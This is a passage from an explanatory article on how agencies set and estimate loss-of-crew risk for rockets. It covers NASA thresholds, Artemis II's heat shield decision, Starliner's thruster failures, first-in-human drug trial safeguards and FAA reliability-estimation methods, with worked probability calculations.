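0.031 × 0.02 + 0.031 × 0.28 = 0.0093, or about 1 in 108

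Engineers then eliminate every gentle shutdown. The rocket fails half as often, but the crew's risk falls only to 1 in 115. An analyst who kept using the 85% average would report 1 in 215.

Escape systems can also kill crews. In 2019 an empty Crew Dragon exploded during a ground test of its escape engines. If an escape system works 90% of the time but kills the crew on one in 2,000 flights that would otherwise have gone well, it is worth having as long as the rocket fails more than about once in 1,800 flights. No rocket's demonstrated reliability is close to high enough to make such a system a bad idea. But this calculation covers only ascent, and an escape system can't help a crew whose heat shield fails during reentry.

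### NASA's limits and NASA's estimates

NASA sets limits on the probability of losing a crew and also estimates that probability, and news reports often mix the two.

| What the figure covers | Probability of losing the crew | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| First two Artemis landings, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | Threshold |
| First two Artemis landings, operations at the Moon | 1 in 40 | Threshold |
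| Station flights, company's vehicle without the station's help | 1 in 200 | Threshold |
| Station flights, ascent and entry only | 1 in 500 | Threshold |
| Station flights, with NASA's operational controls | 1 in 270 | Threshold |
| Crew Dragon's first crewed flight, 2020 | 1 in 276 | Estimate |
| Starliner's first crewed flight, 2024 | 1 in 295 | Estimate |

On the station flights, SpaceX and Boeing carry astronauts to the International Space Station under NASA's commercial crew programme. The two overall thresholds for these flights apply to different parties. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* requires the company to bring the average estimate down to 1 in 200 without counting inspections or other help from the station. The NASA programme has to meet the 1 in 270 limit, but it can count those measures. If the company only just meets 1 in 200, the measures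 have to cut the risk by about a quarter. NASA officials agreed that their documents, which also included a figure of 1 in 150, were "confusing", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays*. The programme could ask headquarters for a waiver if it could not meet 1 in 270.

These limits depended heavily on what engineers could achieve. Bergin (2015), in *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures*, traces them to Constellation, a cancelled programme that aimed in 2005 to be ten times safer than the shuttle, at 1 in 1,000. After studying meteoroids and orbital debris, its engineers decided that this was impossible and settled on 1 in 270. NASA kept that figure for the commercial capsules to hold them to the same standard. It then found that they could not meet it by design alone, again mainly because of debris, and looked for ways to reduce the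 remaining risk in orbit, such as inspecting the capsule, choosing a more sheltered docking port and shortening the stay. NASA's safety advisers pointed out that some of these measures had risks of their own, for example if astronauts had to go outside to inspect the capsule.

Before Crew Dragon's first crewed flight, NASA told Business Insider (2020) that it put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 276 and the risk of a failed mission at 1 in 60. Both estimates were just within the limits of 1 in 270 and 1 in 55. The 2% margin on crew risk means very little, because the estimate for the shuttle still spanned about a factor of two after nearly 30 years of flights.

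Starliner's estimated risk of 1 in 295 was lower than Crew Dragon's, but its flight went much worse. Helium leaked and thrusters failed on the way to the station. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and its two astronauts later returned in Dragon. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026, reports that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as its most serious type of mishap. The inspector general concluded that Boeing's long experience and use of parts that had already flown had made NASA overconfident. Analysts lower a new rocket's failure probability for the same reasons, but here confidence in them obscured problems in a new combination of parts. Starliner's next flight was to carry cargo instead of people.

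### Why the Moon limit is looser

The limit for a Moon landing allows nearly seven times as much risk as the 1 in 200 limit for a company's flight to the space station. An agency spokeswoman quoted in Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts* said such figures vary with flight length, the threat from tiny meteorites and likely radiation exposure. Flight length cannot explain this difference. The station limit covers 210 days, so if a landing mission lasts a month, its limit allows almost 50 times as much risk per day.

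Most of the extra risk comes from the landing. Subtracting the 1 in 40 for lunar operations from the overall 1 in 30 leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch, the journey both ways and the return to Earth. Three-quarters of the allowance is therefore for the time at the Moon, where the crew will use a new lander near the south pole. Slopes there reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees.

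Distance also removes chances to recover from a failure. Astronauts at the station can be home within hours. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that NASA could not rescue a crew stranded in space or on the lunar surface, and NASA does not require its contractors to provide a rescue vehicle. A chance of rescue lowers the calculated risk in the same way as a chance of escape. If a fault stranded one crew in 60 and a rescue would succeed half the time, the risk from that fault would be 1 in 120 with a rescue craft and 1 in 60 without one. However, the rescue craft would have to be ready before the landing, and any crew aboard it would also be at risk.

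NASA still needs a reason to accept the extra risk. Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood (2022), in *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*, argue that setting a limit means weighing the possible harm against the value of the mission, so one limit cannot suit every flight. The first crewed Moon landing in more than 50 years may justify more risk than a routine change of crew. Apollo astronauts faced a risk of about 1 in 10, according to NASA's inspector general, and many people would say that reaching the Moon was worth it. But someone has to judge the mission's value separately from the difficulty of making it safe, because a limit based only on what the builders can achieve won't stop a flight that isn't worth its risk.

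### Artemis II

Artemis II flew around the Moon without landing, so the 1 in 30 limit did not apply to it. Its managers would not give a figure, although NASA had published one for Artemis I. At the briefing on 12 March 2026, John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that NASA had pursued such numbers but that "I'm not sure we understand what they mean". He said that meteoroids and debris ranked highest among the dangers in NASA's models, yet the agency's last two fatal accidents had both begun during launch.

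Honeycutt said that new rockets had succeeded on about half of their first flights, and that a programme that launched regularly might expect to fail about 1 time in 50 on its second or third. But Artemis II would fly about three and a half years after Artemis I. Honeycutt concluded that "we're probably not 1 in 50" and "probably not 1 in 2", according to both *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* and Wattles, in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. Notes on *A day by day description of the entire Artemis 2 manned mission*, from the blog Behind the Black, say Honeycutt added that the risk was "probably 1 in 2", but they also record a plea to reporters not to leave with that figure.

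Those remarks were about the chance that the mission would not go as planned, which is much higher than the chance of losing the crew. The 1 in 2 figure was also a poor starting point, because it describes first flights by all developers, including beginners, and this rocket had already flown once. The long gap between flights was a real concern, since skilled people leave and those who stay get out of practice, but it could not bring back design faults that Artemis I had already exposed. Even if the gap had erased all the benefit of the first flight, the failure probability of a rocket like Cross and Vesely's example would only have risen from 7.0% back to 13.4%. With an 85% chance of escape, the chance of losing the crew during launch would be between 1 in 95 and 1 in 50.

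Re-entry was harder to judge. Orion's heat shield used the same material as Apollo's, but in fewer than 200 large blocks instead of a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells. On Artemis I, chunks of the shield broke off. NASA's engineers concluded that the material was not porous enough, so gas built up inside it until it cracked. By then a similar shield was already on the Artemis II capsule, and replacing it would have caused a long delay and raised costs. NASA kept the shield and chose a steeper return path, which would put the shield under more stress but for a much shorter time.

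Critics wanted NASA to test the new path without a crew first. They included Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had flown on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer quoted in Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, put the risk of a heat shield failure at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, and pointed out that NASA was already preparing a different shield for Artemis III. If a shield failure would have killed the crew, even his lowest estimate of 1 in 50 was about twice the launch risk of 1 in 95, and the two risks together came to about 1 in 33.

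NASA had a good answer, because it had asked an independent team led by Paul Sean Hill, a former director of mission operations, to check the plan. Hill told The Planetary Society that he had expected to reject it, but that his team became convinced after weeks with the data. Two concerned former astronauts met the team in January and afterwards appeared to accept the decision. NASA's critics had less data, and Pope's range was one engineer's judgment. Still, this design had been through only one re-entry, which did not follow the new path, and a new shield would not have flown before.

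The schedule affected other choices too. Hydrogen leaks and then a blocked helium line had already delayed the launch from February to April. NASA decided not to repeat the full practice countdown after the helium repair. Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, said that each filling wears the fuel tanks a little and that a rehearsal would use up days in the April launch window. Tank wear is a safety reason to skip the rehearsal, but saving days is only a scheduling reason, because it does not make a leak less likely.

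The review ended on 12 March with no dissent, and the crew came home safely on 10 April with a much less damaged shield. The safe landing alone would have been weak evidence about the risk, since it had a four in five chance even at the worst end of Pope's range. Honeycutt was right that a single precise number would have been misleading, but managers could have published a range and said what it covered, which would have given reporters a better figure than 1 in 2.

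### What consent can justify

People who understand a danger well and choose to face it can reasonably accept a far higher limit on risk than the public under the flight path, who have no choice. The Artemis II astronauts joined the readiness review by video from Houston, partly to hear the discussion of the heat shield. Bob Behnken and Doug Hurley, who flew the first crewed Dragon, had worked with its designers since 2015. Behnken told SpaceNews that they had probably had more insight than any recent crew, and that they always looked at what was behind the overall loss-of-crew figure.

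Consent makes a risk more acceptable without reducing it, and its value depends on how accurately people were informed. The crew that died on Challenger had agreed to fly a vehicle whose managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, when it was probably closer to 1 in 10. One of the seven, Christa McAuliffe, was a schoolteacher without the background to question that figure. Professional astronauts may also feel unable to refuse, because they have trained to fly and refusing could end their careers. American law requires companies that sell spaceflights to warn passengers of the risks in writing and to tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Such a warning is honest, but it does not let passengers judge whether the risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

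### Flying people on the first flight

The space shuttle could not land without a crew, so two astronauts were aboard for its first launch in 1981. NASA later estimated the risk of that flight at about 1 in 12. The astronauts had ejection seats, but these could help only at low speeds and altitudes, and NASA removed the seats after the early flights. NASA had chosen a design that needed a crew, whereas the Soviet Union's shuttle, Buran, flew and landed with nobody aboard in 1988.

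Cross and Vesely's figures give a rough idea of how much such a choice can increase the crew's risk. The table shows this risk during launch, with an 85% chance of escape where the rocket has an escape system.

| Design | Crew on the first flight | Crew after one successful uncrewed flight |
|---|---|---|
| No escape system | 1 in 7 | 1 in 14 |
| Escape system | 1 in 50 | 1 in 95 |

An escape system and one uncrewed flight together cut the risk nearly thirteenfold, and most of the reduction comes from the escape system. An uncrewed flight can also reveal a fault without killing anyone, but this helps only if somebody acts on it. Apollo astronauts flew on the Saturn V's third flight even though its engines had had problems on the second.

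A test without a crew can reduce uncertainty only about the equipment it carries. NASA's first uncrewed landings on the Moon do not have to include life support or airlocks, and SpaceX's can also omit the elevator that will carry astronauts about 115 feet down to the surface and back. NASA officials told the inspector general that leaving out life support was a careful choice based on risk, cost and schedule. But lunar dust clogged filters and stuck to seals during Apollo, and the crew currently has no other way back into SpaceX's lander if the elevator fails. If those systems account for a fifth of the risk on the surface, even a perfect uncrewed landing will not reduce the uncertainty about that fifth.

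## Deciding whether to go, wait or test again

An agency has to decide how many uncrewed flights to make before it puts people aboard, because each one takes money and time. On Cross and Vesely's figures, the hypothetical rocket's failure probability is 0.134 before its first flight, 0.070 after one clean flight, 0.048 after two and 0.013 after ten. With an escape system that works 85% of the time, the crew's risk of dying during ascent falls from about 1 in 50 before the first flight to 1 in 95 after one clean flight, 1 in 140 after two and 1 in 510 after ten. If the agency's limit is 1 in 100, two clean flights appear to be enough, but that depends on how the agency treats the uncertainty in the estimate.

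### Comparing an uncertain estimate with a limit

The 1 in 140 is a mean, an average over all the values that the rocket's true risk might have. Cross and Vesely do not give a range around it, but a beta distribution with these parameters after n clean flights closely reproduces their figures:

α = 0.147 and β = 0.943 + n

After two successful flights, this curve gives an even chance that the risk to the crew is below about 1 in 3,000, and a 5% chance that it is above 1 in 24. An agency can compare such an estimate with its limit in three ways.

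| What the agency compares | Result after two clean flights | Against a limit of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 140 | Passes |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 24 | Fails |
| Probability that the true risk is above the limit | 19% | Passes if the agency accepts a 20% chance, fails if it accepts 10% |

For a single flight, the mean is the crew's chance of dying given what is known, so it is the right figure for calculating expected deaths. An upper percentile gives more protection against a badly flawed rocket, but it depends heavily on the shape of the curve and could change a lot under another curve with a similar mean. The probability of exceeding the limit is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how far above the limit the risk might be.

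The range also has to describe the particular system being considered. Cross and Vesely give a range of 1 in 16 to 1 in 7 for new rockets from experienced developers. This is much narrower than the curve above, but it describes the average of the whole class, and a particular rocket can be far better or worse than average.

NASA's limit for companies flying to the space station applies to the mean estimate of risk, while the NRC's proposed cut-off for rare reactor accidents applies to the upper 95% bound. Either can be reasonable, but an agency that publishes "1 in 100" without specifying which one it uses has not fully defined its limit.

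### How many uncrewed flights a limit requires

The table gives the number of clean flights this rocket would need to meet various limits. The last column uses the fitted curve, so its larger figures are approximate.

| Limit on loss of crew during ascent | Clean flights needed, using the mean | Clean flights needed, using the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 in 75 | 1 | 9 |
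| 1 in 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 in 200 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 60 |

Few agencies could pay for 12 test flights, let alone 60. A strict rule based on the 95th percentile is practical mainly for a rocket that also launches satellites or cargo, as the Falcon 9 did before it carried astronauts.

Suppose the agency has chosen the mean and a limit of 1 in 100, and its second uncrewed flight fails. If nobody finds the cause, α rises by one, and the probability that the next launch fails becomes:

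1.147 / 3.09 ≈ 0.37

After the failure, the risk to a crew is about 1 in 18. A success would have brought it below 1 in 100, but the rocket would now need 15 more successful flights to reach that level. If engineers find the fault and have good evidence that they have fixed it, the agency might count the flight as half a failure and half a success, and the rocket would then need seven more. Neither flight programme is likely to be affordable, so the decision after a failure usually depends on how well engineers understand the cause.

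### When another test is worth its cost

Another test is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the test and the delay. For the rocket, the most that a test is worth is:

cost of losing a crew × (risk now − average risk after the test)

Suppose losing a crew would cost $10 billion, including the value of the lives, the investigation and years without flights. Suppose also that if a test fails, engineers repair the rocket and bring the risk back to what it was before the test. After one clean flight, the risk to the crew is 0.0105. The next test has a 93% chance of success, which would lower the risk to 0.0072, so the average risk after the test is:

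0.93 × 0.0072 + 0.07 × 0.0105 ≈ 0.0074

The test prevents 0.0031 expected losses of a crew, so it is worth up to about $31 million.

| Clean flights so far | Risk to the crew now | Average risk after one more test | Most that the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 85 | $83 million |
| 1 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 135 | $31 million |
| 2 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 180 | $17 million |
| 10 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 550 | Under $2 million |

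These values cover only the first crewed flight. They would be higher if the same fault could threaten several crews before anyone noticed it. Even so, a dedicated launch costing $100 million would be hard to justify on this basis, while using a cargo flight that was already planned would add little cost beyond that of the delay. The money might also do more good if spent on something other than a test flight. After one clean flight, improving the escape system's success rate from 85% to 90% would lower the crew's risk to about 1 in 143, slightly lower than a second clean flight would.

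The calculation assumes that somebody acts on a failure. If the agency would fly the crew anyway, without finding the fault, a failed test would leave the risk at 0.056, and the average becomes:

0.93 × 0.0072 + 0.07 × 0.056 ≈ 0.0106

Apart from rounding, this is the same as the risk before the test. Even an informative test prevents no harm if its result can't change what anyone does.

An agency also can't use this calculation to justify exceeding its risk limit. If the risk is 1 in 95 and the limit is 1 in 100, the flight is unacceptable even if the next test is not worth $100 million. The agency can still improve the rocket, find a cheaper test or cancel the flight.

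### When waiting adds risk

Delay is dangerous when people depend on something worse in the meantime. If postponing the new rocket means the next crew flies on an old one with a 1 in 60 risk, that crew would have been safer on the new one at 1 in 95. The same reasoning applies to a new drug for patients who will die without treatment.

Hardware also ages during a delay, so a new capsule that arrives late has to visit an older space station. The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) warned that hazards were accumulating on the International Space Station, including leaks from cracks in a Russian module and spacesuits well past their design life.

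Many short delays can be worse for a team than one long one, because people who always expect to launch within six months have little reason to begin a test that takes a year. In the five years before Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts, its launch was officially less than six months away for a total of 41 months, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

### Starting small in drug trials

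Drug developers can limit the harm from a first use by giving a few people a small dose and raising it only if they stay well. In a 2006 trial in London, however, the first dose harmed volunteers.

The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody meant to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that T cells, which help direct the immune system, normally need two signals to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them without one of those signals. On 13 March, six healthy men received it. Within hours they had fever, shock, and failing lungs and kidneys, according to *Immunopathogenesis and treatment of cytokine storm in COVID-19*. All six survived, some with permanent injuries.

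The starting dose was only 1/500 of a dose that had not harmed monkeys, but human T cells reacted far more strongly than the monkeys' did, so the large safety factor was applied to a figure from the wrong species. *TGN1412*, a review of the disaster, finds that too few tests had been done on human cells and that a slight immune reaction in the monkeys should have prompted more caution. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of another part of the antibody, which also helped activate the cells.

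The trial's staff also dosed the men only about ten minutes apart, which left too little time to see how one reacted before treating the next. An expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended changes, and the European Medicines Agency issued guidelines in 2007. For high-risk drugs, developers were to base the first dose on the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans, instead of relying on the highest dose that was harmless to animals. They were also to treat one person first and wait before treating others. In 2017, the agency extended its guidance to later stages of early trials, after a volunteer died in Rennes, France. Staff there had given others in his group another dose the morning after he went into hospital.

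Treating one person first works best against harm that is common and quick. If a drug injures everyone who takes it, one person suffers instead of six. If it injures one person in ten, treating all six together would injure 0.6 people on average. Treating one first, and stopping if that person is injured, lowers the average only to:

0.1 + 0.9 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.55

A crewed rocket launch has no equivalent of the small first dose used in drug trials. The closest option is to fly a small crew, which reduces the number of people who could die but not each person's probability of dying.

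### Starliner in 2024

Starliner's first crewed flight launched on 5 June 2024, carrying astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station, leaving the crew briefly without full control. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should return in the same capsule.

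By August, engineers knew that heat was making a Teflon part in the thrusters swell and restrict the flow of propellant. They still could not predict how much the thrusters could fire before losing power, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). Those thrusters had to keep the capsule steady while larger engines slowed it for re-entry. Boeing said publicly that it was confident in the spacecraft. According to Clark's *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (2025), managers in NASA's commercial crew programme also signalled that they expected the astronauts to return in it, but other parts of NASA disagreed.

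NASA's preflight estimate of a 1 in 295 risk of losing the crew no longer applied, because it was for a capsule with working thrusters. Nobody could replace it with a reliable figure, but NASA did not need an exact one. SpaceX's Dragon could bring the astronauts home, so NASA only had to judge whether Starliner was likely to be more dangerous than Dragon. The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel also pointed out that the parts of the test that needed a crew were complete once Starliner had docked. NASA therefore had little to gain from putting people back aboard.

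On 24 August, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, a decision officials said was unanimous. As a result, two other astronauts lost their places on the next Dragon, and the Starliner crew's trip, planned for about ten days, lasted 286, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*. A longer stay also has risks, but nobody had died aboard the station in more than 20 years of continuous use.

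Starliner landed safely in September. Officials acknowledged that the astronauts would have survived, but stood by their decision. They were right to, since one safe landing is only weak evidence of low risk. A thruster on the crew capsule also failed during the descent, and officials said at the time that a backup had prevented any loss of performance. NASA's later investigation considered the failure much more serious, because a crew would have died if the backup had failed too.

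### What later reviews found

In January 2025 the safety panel praised NASA for demanding proof that Starliner was safe, instead of making doubters prove that it was dangerous. The panel's view was less favourable by December, when Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former shuttle commander, told a public meeting that NASA should have ruled out a crewed return on Starliner from the start, unless engineers could show that the failures would not recur. According to Clark, Precourt said that many of those involved thought they were supposed to work towards a return on Starliner, and that it was unclear who owned the risk.

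An independent team appointed by NASA interviewed 66 people, and NASA released its report on 19 February 2026. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, and one compared arguing against the prevailing view to pushing a rock uphill. In 2024 the programme's manager, Steve Stich, had said the discussions were tense but involved no yelling, whereas several people told the investigators that there had been yelling. The panel's first account was much more favourable, probably because its members had sat in on formal reviews and spoken to senior leaders.

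The investigators traced the trouble to NASA's hands-off contract, Boeing's poor systems engineering, and a culture in the crew programme of putting too much weight on having two companies able to fly astronauts. Roulette (2026) reports that NASA officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing because they feared it might leave the programme. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted much of the blame on the agency's behalf. When NASA (2026) finally classified the flight as a mishap, it acknowledged that the wish for two providers had influenced engineering decisions.

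The worst decisions about Starliner came before the crewed launch. Thrusters had failed on both of its uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. Two clean flights would have lowered the estimated risk considerably. According to Aerospace America, Isaacman said that the investigations had often stopped before they found the real cause and had sometimes identified the wrong one. NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the thrusters' overheating. The tests also did not reveal that the system for leaving orbit had never had the required backups, which nobody noticed until shortly before the crew launched (SpaceQ, 2026).

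NASA has now chosen to test again. In September 2026 it announced an uncrewed cargo flight for December or January, to be followed by a crewed flight by 2028. A month later, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gave the date of the cargo flight as January 2027. The flight will test changes that keep the thrusters cooler. But Boeing won't finish redesigning the thruster valves or install new thrusters on the crew capsule until after that flight, so on the current plan those parts will first fly in space with astronauts aboard. The cargo flight can therefore provide good evidence about thruster heating but very little about the new valves.

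### Signs of a bad decision

Relaxing a limit after seeing the estimate is a mistake that is easy to defend. If the hypothetical rocket has made one clean flight and its estimated risk is 1 in 95, a manager can truthfully say that the difference from a limit of 1 in 100 is too small to measure. But once the limit is 1 in 95, the same argument would justify accepting 1 in 90. An agency may have good reasons to relax a limit, such as a more valuable mission, but they should be just as convincing to someone who has not seen the estimate. Waivers deserve the same suspicion. Before Starliner's return, somebody waived a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew capsule, and one of those thrusters then failed. The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not work out how the waiver decision had been made or find adequate data to support it.

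A reversed burden of proof is hard to spot, because the people involved may sincerely believe that safety comes first. It helps to ask what happens if the data remain inconclusive. If the crew would still fly, the doubters have to prove danger, whatever the official policy. This question matters most at first use, when the data are usually inconclusive.

Dissent can also go unrecorded. Ten days before the Starliner decision, NASA officials said there had been no formal dissents because there was no decision yet to dissent from. That was procedurally correct, but people had already been arguing for two months. NASA had also not declared a mishap or a close call. Doing so would have brought in independent investigators and put the event on the official record much sooner. According to NASA, the panel recommended in its next annual report that the agency make such declarations promptly. A simple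 precaution is to have each group write down its own risk estimate, and what evidence would change its mind, before managers announce which outcome they expect.

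## Updating the estimate after first use

One successful flight is weak evidence. If one analyst puts a new rocket's failure probability at 50% and another puts it at 10%, a success favours the second estimate by only 9 to 5, whereas a failure would favour the first by 5 to 1.

How far each analyst should move depends on how firmly they held the starting estimate. If w is the weight of that estimate, measured in imaginary flights, the update is:

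new estimate = (w × starting estimate + failures) / (w + flights)

| Starting estimate | Weight | After 1 clean flight | After 10 clean flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 flights | 33% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 10 flights | 45% | 25% |
| 10% | 2 flights | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10 flights | 9.1% | 5.0% |

A starting estimate with a weight of w flights halves after w flights without a failure. Cross and Vesely's starting estimate comes from 151 launches but has a weight of only about one flight, because individual rockets differ so much from the average.

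### The FAA's rules after two flights

Once a rocket has flown twice, the FAA's 2005 guide replaces the figure for its reference class with one based on the rocket's own record. The new figure is the midpoint of a 60% confidence interval. For two failures in eight launches, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.46, so the estimate is 0.28. For no failures in eight, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the value of p that gives a 20% chance of such a record:

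(1 − p)^8 = 0.20, so p ≈ 0.18, and the midpoint is 0.09

The guide also accepts a uniform prior, which gives 0.30 and 0.10 for the same two records. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses that prior for parts of driverless cars.

Switching to the rocket's own record causes odd jumps in the estimated failure probability. After two successful flights, the estimate falls from 0.86 to 0.28 for a first-time developer and from 0.40 to the same 0.28 for an experienced one. An analyst who had started from Cross and Vesely's class, which has an upper limit of 0.13, would have to more than double the estimate after two successes.

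The FAA's 2025 draft has operators keep the data on similar vehicles and update it with their own flights. Suppose an experienced developer starts from a record of 5 failures in 18 launches of similar vehicles and then has eight flights without a failure. If the older launches count fully, the estimate is 5/26, or 19%. If each counts as a quarter of a new flight, the estimate is 10%. The operator can drop the data on similar vehicles only after enough flights to show that its own rocket is clearly different. The estimate should not normally be lower than the rocket's own failure rate, so a rocket with two failures in eight flights would normally stay at 25% or above, even if similar vehicles have failed less often.

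The draft includes a check on the whole method. After a failure, the operator counts the flights since the previous one and reconsiders the method if:

flights between the last two failures < 1 / (1.5 × predicted failure probability)

In the FAA's example, a rocket fails on flights 3, 10 and 40, and the predicted probability of failure for flight 40 was 8%. The last two failures are 30 flights apart, which is more than the minimum of 8.3, so the prediction method can be kept.

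This check gives many false alarms. If the 8% estimate is exactly right, there is still a 49% chance that the next failure comes within eight flights and triggers the check. If the true figure is 16%, the chance is 75%. A triggered check is therefore weak evidence that the method is wrong, although this false alarm rate is acceptable for a prompt to look again, which is how the FAA describes the check. The check also cannot detect a prediction that was too high, because a long gap between failures never triggers it.

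### A forecast for Falcon 9

Everett and Dezfuli made their forecast after the Falcon 9's nineteenth flight, its first failure. They assumed that reliability would grow along a smooth curve:

R = 1 − αT^(−β)

R is the probability that flight number T succeeds, α is the failure probability on the first flight, and β sets how quickly that probability falls. The curve comes from J. T. Duane, who noticed a similar pattern in aircraft equipment in the 1960s. With β at 0.45, the failure probability halves by about flight 5, again by flight 22 and again by flight 102, so each halving takes nearly five times as many flights as the last.

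They treated every value of α as equally likely. For β they used a triangular distribution from −0.5 to 1 with its peak at 0.45, because tests meant to improve reliability usually give values between 0.3 and 0.6, and the values for the shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV ranged from 0.41 to 0.50. They then calculated how likely each pair of values was to produce 18 successes followed by a failure.

On its own, that record suggests the rocket was getting slightly less reliable. The prior outweighed it because most rockets improve and a single late failure could easily be chance. The average forecast for flight 20 was 93.8% reliability, with a 90% range from 83.9% to 99.1%. By flight 40, the expected reliability was 95%, with a 5% chance of 99.4% or better.

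By 29 November 2026 the Falcon 9 had flown 706 times. Of the 687 flights after the forecast, one failed to deliver its satellites, a success rate of 99.85%. On that flight, the 354th, in July 2024, the upper-stage engine broke apart when it restarted. The rocket had made 334 successful flights between the 2015 failure and this one. CBS News' *SpaceX Falcon 9 second stage engine suffers catastrophic in-flight failure* gives 344, apparently because it includes ten launches of the larger Falcon Heavy. AmericaSpace's *Falcon 9 Suffers Anomaly, Breaking 325-Flight String of Successes* (2024) gives 325 because it starts counting after the pad explosion of 2016.

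### Why the rocket did better than the forecast

The forecast was reasonable for the period it covered. It implied about 1.2 failures from flight 20 to flight 40, with at least a 30% chance of none. No rocket failed in flight, but the pad explosion destroyed a rocket and its satellite during those months. Counting the explosion gives one loss, which is close to the forecast.

The forecast looks much worse when extended. If the average failure probability had kept falling at the rate predicted between flights 20 and 40, SpaceX would have had about 19 failures in those 687 flights.

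A pessimistic prior for the first flight explains little of this gap. Without reliability growth, one failure in 19 flights gives a failure probability of 9.5% with a uniform prior and 5.7% with a prior that matches Cross and Vesely's figures. The second result is close to the 6.2% that Everett and Dezfuli got with growth included. The failure on flight 19 kept the estimate high with either prior.

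The growth curve explains more, because the prior ruled out any β above 1, and β would have to be about 1.6 for the failure probability to fall from 6.2% at flight 20 to 0.15% by flight 200. Everett and Dezfuli also calculated that if the rocket then flew without failure to flight 129, which they considered unlikely, its reliability at flight 20 would in hindsight be 98.1% instead of 93.8%. The Falcon 9 did fly to flight 129 without failure, but even starting from 98.1%, β would have to be about 1.1, which is still above the prior's limit.

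A smooth curve also fits Falcon 9's history badly, because SpaceX improved the rocket in steps, as NASA did with the shuttle. Investigators traced the 2015 failure to a steel strut that broke at about a fifth of its rated load. SpaceX stopped using those struts and began pull-testing every replacement. It introduced a new version later that year and another, Block 5, in 2018. Block 5 has failed once in 650 flights. SpaceX also recovers most of its boosters, so engineers can inspect hardware that has flown.

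The Falcon 9 is also exceptional. Russia's Proton has flown 431 times since 1965, and about 11% of those launches were not fully successful, so long experience does not guarantee high reliability. The Atlas V has done far better, with 100 consecutive successes by July 2026. In 2016 nobody could know which of these the Falcon 9 would resemble, and the forecast did allow for a rocket this good, with a 5% chance of 99.4% reliability or better. The growth curve probably caused most of the long-range error, but a single rocket, remembered because it did so well, is too little evidence to be sure.

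### When to discard the old record

The FAA says that some redesigns can reduce how much earlier flights count toward the estimate. Its examples include a new or much larger stage, a different type of propulsion, a large increase in performance, a new heat-shield material and a change of developer. The agency prefers estimates built up by stage or phase of flight, which limits how much earlier data an analyst has to discard. If a rocket gets a new upper stage, the analyst can still use the first stage's record, although the two stages still have to work together.

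Discarding a record removes the successes along with the failures. After one failure in 19 flights, the 2005 method gives a failure probability of about 0.08. Treating the next version as a new rocket from an experienced developer would raise the estimate back to 0.40. A builder therefore has a reason to call its rocket new only when the old record is worse than that of the reference class, which is when a regulator should be most suspicious of the claim.

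### How much credit a repair deserves

Suppose a rocket has failed twice in eight flights and the builder says it has fixed both causes. With a uniform prior, the estimated failure probability is 30% if both failures count in full, 20% if each counts as half, and 10% if neither counts. The FAA's 2005 guide allowed adjustments for repairs, but only within the 60% interval. The lower end of that interval is also 10%, so an analyst following the guide could go as low as one who ignored both failures.

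Repairing a fault rarely justifies discounting the failure entirely. A failure is evidence about both a specific fault, which engineers may be able to remove, and the builder that let it through. The guide suggests giving more weight to a failure that shows poor quality control, since the same weakness may have left other faults. A sensible weight for a repaired failure is the chance that the repair did not work, plus an allowance for similar undiscovered faults.

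United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had to make this judgment about its Vulcan rocket. On Vulcan's second flight, in October 2024, one of the solid-fuel boosters lost its nozzle. Tribou reports in *Space Force won’t launch Vulcan rockets until booster problem solved* that ULA's chief executive at the time blamed a manufacturing defect and said the company had corrected it. The third flight had no problems, but another booster lost its nozzle on the fourth, in February 2026.

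The clean flight had been poor evidence for the repair. If someone was 80% confident in it beforehand, and an unrepaired fault would appear on half of all flights, one clean flight would raise that confidence only to:

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.89

### Counting near misses

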